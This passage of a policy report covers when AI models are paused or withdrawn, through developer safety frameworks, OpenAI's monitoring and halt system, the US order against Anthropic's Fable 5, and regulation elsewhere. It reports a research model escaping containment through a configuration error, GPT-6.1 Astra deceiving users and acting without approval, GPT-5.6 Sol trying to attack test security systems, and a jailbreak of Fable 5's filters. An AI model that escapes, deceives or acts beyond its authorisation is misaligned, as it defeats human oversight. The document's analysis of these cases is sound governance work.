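| OpenAI | Capability, then a judgment of the remaining risk | 50 deaths or $1 billion for severe harm, none for pulling a model | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Incident plan with no published threshold for withdrawal |
| Anthropic | Capability, then a judgment of risks and benefits | A doubling of AI progress, among others, but none for pulling a model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Regular risk reports, discretionary pause |
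| Google DeepMind (2025) | Capability | None for pulling a model | Internal governance bodies | Mainly a rule for release |
| Meta (2025) | Whether the model would enable a catastrophe | None for pulling a model | Senior leaders | Mainly a rule for release |
| xAI (2025) | Measured behavior; likelihood of a catastrophe | Under 50% dishonesty, under 5% of restricted queries answered | Staff responsible for each risk | Temporary shutdown if a catastrophe becomes more likely |

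### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

OpenAI's clearest published rule for stopping something applies inside the company and came out of the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behavior, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

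The same post describes a new monitoring system for training and tests. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

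This rule has a trigger, a threshold, a deadline and a response, and it calls for a pause when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the monitored activity, and pauses delay research. But the company can accept a pause that may be unnecessary more easily in a laboratory than in ChatGPT, where it would interrupt millions of people.

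The September pause began when monitors caught the research model exploiting a configuration error to get online. OpenAI spent September 20 to October 1 investigating and closing the gap. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported in its headline that the company's "kill switch" had failed during the incident.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI workloads. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* summarizes how it works, based on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If a model reaches the internet, work pauses automatically. For other problems, somebody has to order the job to stop, and Control Room cuts off the research model's output within 35 seconds of that order. If Control Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models also stops, which is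 a sensible precaution after a reported failure of the earlier mechanism.

OpenAI now divides a model's path to the public into stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move:

- **Research:** the model trains without live internet access in an isolated environment. Teams of OpenAI's own models try to break out, to test the barriers.
- **Use by employees:** OpenAI first tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Employees can then use it with access to the internet and company systems.
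- **Public release:** OpenAI runs more tests and examines the alerts from employees' use. Outside organizations also test the most capable models.

OpenAI wants to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable, already used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. A safety case could make it easier to decide later to pull a model, because it records the assumptions behind the release and staff can see when one fails. OpenAI's governance framework already requires something close to this. The company must document why it accepts a model's risks and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. If it published those conditions, outsiders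 would have at least part of a criterion for withdrawal.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the failed tests included ones for honesty.

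Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the BBC that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it was doing and sometimes acted without approval (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI cancels launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after critical security issues*). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that deception had increased and that the model had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. These are faults of behavior, so the decision to cancel the launch went beyond the capability tiers. OpenAI had already decided, after GPT-4o's flattery, that deception could block a launch.

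OpenAI has not published its threshold. Outsiders don't know how often GPT-6.1 Astra deceived users, what rate would have been acceptable, or whether the company compared the model with a fixed standard or with its predecessor. A fixed standard would also apply to models already in use, whereas a rule that a new model can't be worse than its predecessor would block one even if it behaved better than some models customers were still using.

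OpenAI published test results for the first Astra, but no figure at which a model already on sale would fail. The tests gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests that simulated the original test environment, and Astra never did. OpenAI did not announce that it would withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. It pointed out that the tests ran without the safeguards in customers' versions, and that those safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is a reasonable defense, and Sol's misconduct was also less dangerous because it was a less capable hacker than Astra.

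A developer can justify a stricter standard before release because customers have not yet built anything that would break if the model were held back. But if the standard for released models is lower, the developer should be able to say how much lower. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and without knowing the pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much it had to improve on the version that failed.

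### Standards for how a model should behave

A company needs some account of what its model should have done before it can call an output a failure. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) reorganized it in October around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. GPT-6.1 Astra clearly deviated from these values when it misled users, which conflicts with honesty, and when it acted without approval, which conflicts with faithfulness to human intent.

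Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which it uses to shape its Claude models. Under the constitution, Claude should, among many other things, give balanced information on political questions. Anthropic also plans, under its safety policy, to have AI search the records of its development work for training processes or data that conflict with the constitution. This could reveal the cause of a deviation before anyone sees a bad answer.

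Such documents help because they provide a standard for judging a failure, beyond how embarrassing it was. When xAI blamed an unauthorized change for Grok's replies about South Africa, for example, it could say the change violated its stated policies and values. Without written rules, a company can decide after each scandal whether the model misbehaved.

Developers' rules describe how a model should behave, but not how far it can deviate before it should be suspended. They exist to guide training and to help a model choose between possible answers, so their writers had little reason to include instructions for the staff who handle incidents. Suspending a model for any deviation would mean suspending it permanently, because large models deviate constantly. If a model gave a billion answers a day and one in 100,000 was unfair to a political party, it would give 10,000 unfair answers every day.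 A usable threshold would need to account for how often a fault occurs, how bad it is and how many people see it.

The October revision probably makes this harder. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgment in cases their instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but it is easier to show that a model broke a specific instruction than that it took too little care.

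### Why political and offensive outputs have no thresholds

OpenAI's governance framework comes closest to addressing politics under "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations. The company calls its approach "exploratory" and has not described any tiers for this risk, though it has for hacking and weapons. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had decided to handle these risks through its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and through monitoring after release. Both measures mainly target people who misuse a model. They don't cover a model that gives an honest user a slanted account of an election or accuses a senator of an invented crime.

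The companies would probably reply that such cases need judgment. Whether a sentence is hateful can depend on who wrote it, whom it is about and whether the user asked for a quotation. If a fixed number of offensive posts triggered suspension, a company's opponents could provoke that many on purpose, much as users provoked offensive posts from Tay. Monitoring after release also suits political persuasion better than a laboratory test does, since a persuasive message may be harmless until somebody sends a million copies.

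This is a good argument against a purely mechanical rule, but it doesn't explain why the companies publish detailed thresholds for some risks and none for others, because weapons and cyber risks need judgment too. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that ruling out that a model had crossed one threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like", yet it kept publishing thresholds. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also leaves the judgment to people, but it sets how long they have and what happens if they can't decide.

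A better explanation is that thresholds for weapons are less controversial than thresholds for political slant. Almost everyone agrees that a model should not help start an epidemic, so a company can announce a limit without offending many customers. To set a limit on political slant, it would have to define a neutral answer, and critics could cite every later decision as evidence that it had favored one side. Publishing no limit avoids that dispute at first, but it leaves staff to decide what counts as neutral during a scandal, when the people complaining loudest may have the most influence.

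## When do governments force a model offline?

On June 12, 2026, the US government made Anthropic switch off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. No company in the famous chatbot scandals had chosen to switch off a leading general-purpose model that other businesses were already using in their products. Anthropic restored both models within three weeks, but the government never published any standard that they had failed or later met. Elsewhere, lawmakers have written down grounds for removing a model, ranging from misuse of personal data to disloyalty to the socialist system.

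### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, which can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic added filters to Fable 5, the public version, to block dangerous hacking requests. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organizations in Project Glasswing, a program for fixing flaws before attackers find them.

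Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on June 11 during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading companies' models.

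The government acted the next day. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before Anthropic could give any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order applied worldwide, including to foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

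Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software lost it without warning. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check for indirect use too, since a sales or coding tool might send requests to a model its users had never chosen. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5.

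Access came back in stages. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

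### The government's case

Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too dangerous to give the public without strong safeguards. If Fable 5's release was acceptable only because of its filters, evidence of a flaw in them weakened the case for keeping it online. Officials could not know how serious the flaw was, and attackers might have exploited it while officials investigated. A successful attack on a bank or a power grid would be irreversible, unlike a suspension, which a government can lift in a day.

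David Sacks, a White House adviser, made much of this argument in a public post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take the model down, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that made a cyberweapon usable could not be serious. He accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety, said the government had acted "reluctantly", and expected it to lift the order once the company had fixed the jailbreak.

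Other officials were angrier. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another said of the company, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), "They came to every fork in the road and took the wrong fork." An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to fix anything.

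Officials also told Axios that they had singled out Anthropic's models because no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos. They said any model that did would have to go through the government first. This is a kind of threshold, though Anthropic's models were the only published reference point for it.

Some of the stated reasons concerned foreign access rather than the jailbreak. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White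 House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak, and no official has published evidence for it.

Anthropic's behavior on the phone with officials can affect how a regulator responds, even though it has little bearing on how dangerous the model was. A regulator that can't rely on a company to fix a fault has more reason to order a shutdown. But Anthropic's sources and the officials give incompatible accounts of the calls, and neither side has released a record of them.

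### Anthropic's answer

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which is a party to the dispute. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that officials had described the problem only verbally. It said the demonstration it had reviewed exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers", because no developer knows how to make a model that nobody can jailbreak.

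Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic had chosen to share the report with her, so she was not a neutral reviewer. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from companies such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

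If Anthropic's tests are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what people could already do, but the next one could be more harmful. Anthropic itself thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak one day, which would unlock a whole class of dangerous abilities at once. That risk supports the government's argument, but it already existed on June 9. According to a source close to the company, Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned release and officials had not objected. Another source said officials had tested Fable 5 and approved it. To justify a reversal three days later, officials needed to have learned something new and serious, and the public information about Amazon's findings doesn't amount to that.

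According to press reports during the dispute, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but they settled for a new filter that stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If they found the old ones that strong, it is unclear why Fable 5 had to stay offline for the whole period.

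*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions from Lutnick's letter of June 30. Anthropic must look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these conditions specifies what rate of successful jailbreaks would be too high. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, partly because governments had no agreed basis for deciding when to act.

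### A legal power without published criteria

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs a license from now on. The department can send such a letter without the public consultation that a general rule would require. Reuters reported that this was the first time the department had used its power over emerging technologies under a 2018 law in this way.

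Lawyers disagree about whether export rules cover a chatbot. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible at first sight, since the rules cover technology as well as goods and treat disclosure to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Model weights fit that description best, but users of Fable 5 never received the weights. Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyberweapon. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not.

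Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. It also restricted foreign nationals from every country, although the provision it relied on concerns military intelligence users in specified countries. The government could answer that access gives away some of the technology, because rivals can train a copy on a model's replies (distillation). But export rules let companies share compiled programs with foreigners inside the country, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from them.

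On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions seeking the missing criteria, published by the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the factual basis for the order, who had evaluated the model, and whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade the department to restore access, and who would decide.

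In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House hearing that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had assessed the risks itself and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the body that does such work, but the assessment remains unpublished. He confirmed that the order had not gone through a review by several departments and said the law did not require one.

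Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. The 2018 law exempts export control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court, which leaves mainly claims that the order was unconstitutional or that officials exceeded their powers. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, sued over the order on June 23. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change" and did not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

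Ten days before the order, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly disclaimed any power to create "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirements", in the words of Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), three agencies were to use a classified process to set the level of hacking ability at which a model is covered.

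The arrangement is voluntary in name, but officials have suggested they may act against companies that stay out. Kessler told the House that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". In October Emil Michael, a senior defense official, vowed to use export controls if AI companies did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. That month Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, found that the government had still not released its framework and that nobody outside could tell which models it covered. Classifying the threshold may be justified if publishing it would help attackers, but it also prevents a developer from showing that it was treated the same as its rivals.

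### The feud between Anthropic and the administration

The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months before Fable 5 appeared. Sacks had called the company "woke" and accused it of scaring the public to win favorable regulation. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but the company insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and in March labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of military contracts.

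Courts have split over that label, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth imposed under two laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 and rejected the retaliation claim (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly during a military operation. In June the same administration had ordered a sudden shutdown that affected civilian customers.

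Officials deny that the feud with Anthropic had anything to do with the export controls. Hegseth made that denial harder to believe when he celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Axios also reported that the administration disliked the politics of a security expert Anthropic had recruited to its side.

There is also evidence of a security motive. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to about 50 organizations beyond a government-approved list, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The warning about the jailbreak came from an investor with billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic's success. Anthropic was not the only target. In late June the administration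 also asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 to approved customers, though it made that request before a wide release and gave Anthropic an order after one.

Both motives may have played a part. The government could have refuted the charge of favoritism by giving its reasons and testing rival models in the same way. Instead, it left outsiders to judge its motives from angry quotations. Relations have not recovered. In October, Michael described Anthropic's return to the Pentagon as off the table, according to *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026).

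### Written grounds for removal

Other rules give clearer grounds, but they protect very different things.

| Rule | What can lead to removal | Values in the trigger | Reasons and evidence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence | National security | Private letter, no published evidence | Narrow review by courts |
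| EU privacy law, as Italy applied it | Unlawful or inaccurate use of personal data | Privacy, protection of children | Written reasons, though an urgent order can come first | Courts |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Banned content that a provider fails to correct | State security, socialist values, public morals | Reasons required by general law | Official review or courts, both under Party leadership |
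| EU AI Act | Breach of duties or a systemic risk | Health, safety, fundamental rights, society | Exact grounds, normally after a hearing | EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing; the law requires reports | Life and property | Companies' own reports | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
| US order on "woke AI" | Breach of a federal contract | Accuracy, "ideological neutrality" | Contract terms, with time to fix the fault | Contract appeals boards or a federal court |

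### Italy and personal data

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first Western regulator to force a major chatbot offline. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, effective immediately. Citing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, the Garante said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had shown no legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. It also treated ChatGPT's false statements about real people as inaccurate processing of their data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

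The Garante acted before OpenAI could defend itself, much as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic. But in April it published a list of conditions for lifting the order, with deadlines. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, choose a valid legal basis, let people object to training, and add an age check. Anyone could check most of this on the website. ChatGPT returned on April 28. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not technically correct false statements and offered to delete the data instead. The Garante accepted this for the time being, so here, as with Fable 5, a regulator settled for what was technically possible.

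In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same affair. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed to a court in Rome. The GDPR gives anyone subject to a regulator's binding decision the right to challenge it in court.

In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante found this answer wholly inadequate and ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. It could act on their refusal to accept its authority, without first proving that anyone had been harmed.

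The order did not concern political censorship, although users had noticed that DeepSeek's chatbot avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Privacy law gives a regulator power over what a chatbot says only if an answer contains personal data. The order also did not affect downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open model.

### Political content in China

Chinese law explicitly restricts political content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article that bans this dissent also bans ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information, which many other countries would also restrict.

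China's measures for AI services offered to the public on the mainland put correction before removal. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, retrain or otherwise adjust the model, and report the matter to the authorities. If the provider breaks the rules and no other law sets a penalty, officials can warn it and order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or if the case is serious. They can also have foreign services blocked.

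China also has numerical pass marks for political and offensive answers, which American developers lack. A February 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee calls for acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

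These numbers show that a government can write thresholds for political speech. China can do so because an authority decides which answers are correct and doesn't have to persuade its opponents. Chinese administrative law entitles a company to reasons, and the company can ask for an official review or sue. But the courts answer to the same Party whose values the rule protects, so a company has little hope of proving that a politically unwelcome answer was acceptable.

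### Serious incidents and systemic risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations. Such an incident does not automatically lead to a model's removal, but providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track serious incidents, report them without undue delay and consider corrective measures.

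The European Commission holds the power to remove a general-purpose model and has been able to use it since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, then ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

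"Necessary and appropriate" is a loose threshold, and the Act defines systemic risk broadly. The definition includes negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or "society as a whole" that can spread at scale, which could in principle cover a chatbot that misled voters across a continent. But the code of practice that the Commission endorsed in 2025 concentrates on four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Like the developers' own frameworks, it sets no limit for ordinary offensive or one-sided answers.

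The EU differs most from the US order in its procedure. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to respond before acting. It can skip this in an emergency, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and review the decision. The provider can go to the EU's courts. Under these rules, a regulator faced with the Amazon report could still have acted in a day, but Anthropic would have received written grounds that a court could review.

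### California's reporting duty

California chose not to give its officials the power to force a model offline. SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, instead requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either leads to injury, and catastrophes involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to escape controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

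California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law gives nobody the power to withdraw a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 covers only physical injury, large financial losses and loss of control, which avoids disputes over speech. Its future depends partly on Congress. According to Pillsbury (2026), a draft federal bill in June 2026 would have temporarily overridden some state AI laws.

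### "Woke AI" and federal contracts

Trump's July 23, 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is the American rule that deals most directly with political slant. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers accuracy, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

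The penalty is the loss of a contract. Agencies must give a vendor a reasonable time to fix a violation, after which they can terminate the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to collect basic documentation about each model. Vendors must also give users a way to report outputs that break the rules. A vendor can challenge a termination before a contract appeals board or the Court of Federal Claims. Anthropic had less recourse in June and more at stake, since losing access to every foreign user does more damage than losing a government customer.

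The order is even-handed in its general wording but not in its examples. The only ideology it names as a threat to accuracy is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which it associates with ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Its examples of failure include a model that changed the race of the Founding Fathers, clearly a reference to Google's Gemini images. A model built to deny that racial discrimination exists would violate the same principles, but the order gives no such example.

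Intent is also hard to prove. Most political slant probably comes from training data and the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers, so a vendor can truthfully say it never planned the result. Neither the order nor the guidance sets a threshold for slant, so an official who wants to end a contract has to decide which answers are biased, and then whether somebody intended the bias.

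## Do the thresholds contain value judgments?

Setting a threshold for pulling a model requires a value judgment about how much worse it is to leave a harmful model running than to suspend a harmless one. A developer can use evidence to estimate how likely harm is, but not to determine how much risk is too much. Philosophers of science worked out the reasons in the 1950s, in a debate that used vaccines and ball bearings as examples.

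### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the best-known version of the argument from inductive risk in 1953, and Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, quotes it at length before attacking it. Rudner argued that because evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". Suppose a factory tests samples from a batch of polio vaccine and a batch of roller-skate bearings, and finds the two batches equally likely to be sound. The factory might reasonably ship the bearings and hold back the vaccine, because a bad vaccine could give children polio.

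Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that such judgments enter long before anyone accepts a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists examined its rat liver slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumors each time. The seven experts who did the last count, at the paper industry's request, disagreed so much that they settled doubtful slides by majority vote. Treating doubtful growths as harmless makes dioxin look safer, at some risk to the public, while treating them as cancer may burden industry with needless rules. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

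People who label a chatbot's answers as hateful or acceptable also have to decide doubtful cases. If a company will suspend a model once 1% of its answers are hateful, whether the model is suspended depends on those decisions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the same reasoning to conclusions that researchers draw from machine-learning tests. In its example, low scores in a prediction contest suggest that nobody can predict people's life outcomes well. Governments that wrongly accept this conclusion may pass up useful policies, while those that wrongly reject it may waste money on algorithms that don't work.

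Douglas limited the argument in two ways. Values help decide how much evidence to demand, but they are not evidence, so wanting a model to be dangerous is no reason to believe that it is. Values also matter little when there is almost no chance of being wrong.

### A formula for the threshold

The Bayes criterion, as described in Jeffrey's paper, makes the argument exact. Under this criterion, a rational person multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability, adds up the products for each action, and chooses the action with the higher total.

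Let *p* be the probability that leaving a model up would do serious harm, meaning more harm than removing it would. Let *F* be the loss from wrongly suspending a model and *M* the loss from wrongly leaving one up. Each loss is how much worse the mistake is than the right decision, so right decisions have a loss of zero.

| | Serious harm would follow (probability *p*) | No serious harm would follow (probability 1 − *p*) |
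|---|---|---|
| Leave the model up | *M* | 0 |
| Suspend it | 0 | *F* |

The expected cost of leaving the model up is *p* × *M*, and the expected cost of suspending it is (1 − *p*) × *F*. Suspension is the better choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*. Adding *pF* to both sides gives *p*(*F* + *M*) > *F*, so the rule is to suspend when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Only the relative weight of a missed harm and a wrongful suspension matters, since doubling both weights leaves the threshold unchanged. A company can therefore set the threshold without putting a price on a hateful post, as long as it decides how many wrongful suspensions it would accept to avoid one missed harm.

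Suppose two reviewers agree that a model has a 30% chance of doing serious harm. The first thinks a missed harm is nine times as bad as a wrongful suspension, so *F* is 1, *M* is 9 and the threshold is 10%, which means suspending the model. The second thinks the two errors are equally bad, which raises the threshold to 50%, and so keeps the model running. Neither has been dishonest or misread the evidence. More testing would make them agree only if it moved the estimate below 10%, where both would keep the model running, or above 50%, where both would suspend it.

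### Unequal weights for different groups

The same formula can produce unequal responses even if no one states a bias. Suppose a chatbot insults group A in March and group B in April. The insults are equally severe, reach the same number of people, and each carry a 20% chance of serious harm. The reviewer feels the first insult more strongly and sets *M* at 9 for group A but 3 for group B.

| Case | *F* | *M* | Threshold | *p* | Expected cost of leaving up | Expected cost of suspending | Decision |
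|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 1 | 9 | 10% | 30% | 2.7 | 0.7 | Suspend |
| Second reviewer | 1 | 1 | 50% | 30% | 0.3 | 0.7 | Leave up |
| Insult to group A | 1 | 9 | 10% | 20% | 1.8 | 0.8 | Suspend |
| Insult to group B | 1 | 3 | 25% | 20% | 0.6 | 0.8 | Leave up |

The company's written policy could be the same in both months: suspend the model if the expected harm outweighs the loss from suspension. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, and the reviewer may not notice the difference between them. Bias can also enter through *F*, because someone who finds the insult to group B funny may consider it satire and see its removal as a loss.

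Unequal weights are sometimes justified. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where they endanger vulnerable people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Similarly, one could argue that an insult does more damage to a group that already faces violence. If so, the two failures differ in severity, and treating them differently is not an asymmetric response. But the oil and gas rule names the places it protects, so a facility's owner can read it and object. A developer that never states its weights can later explain any difference in treatment as a difference in severity.

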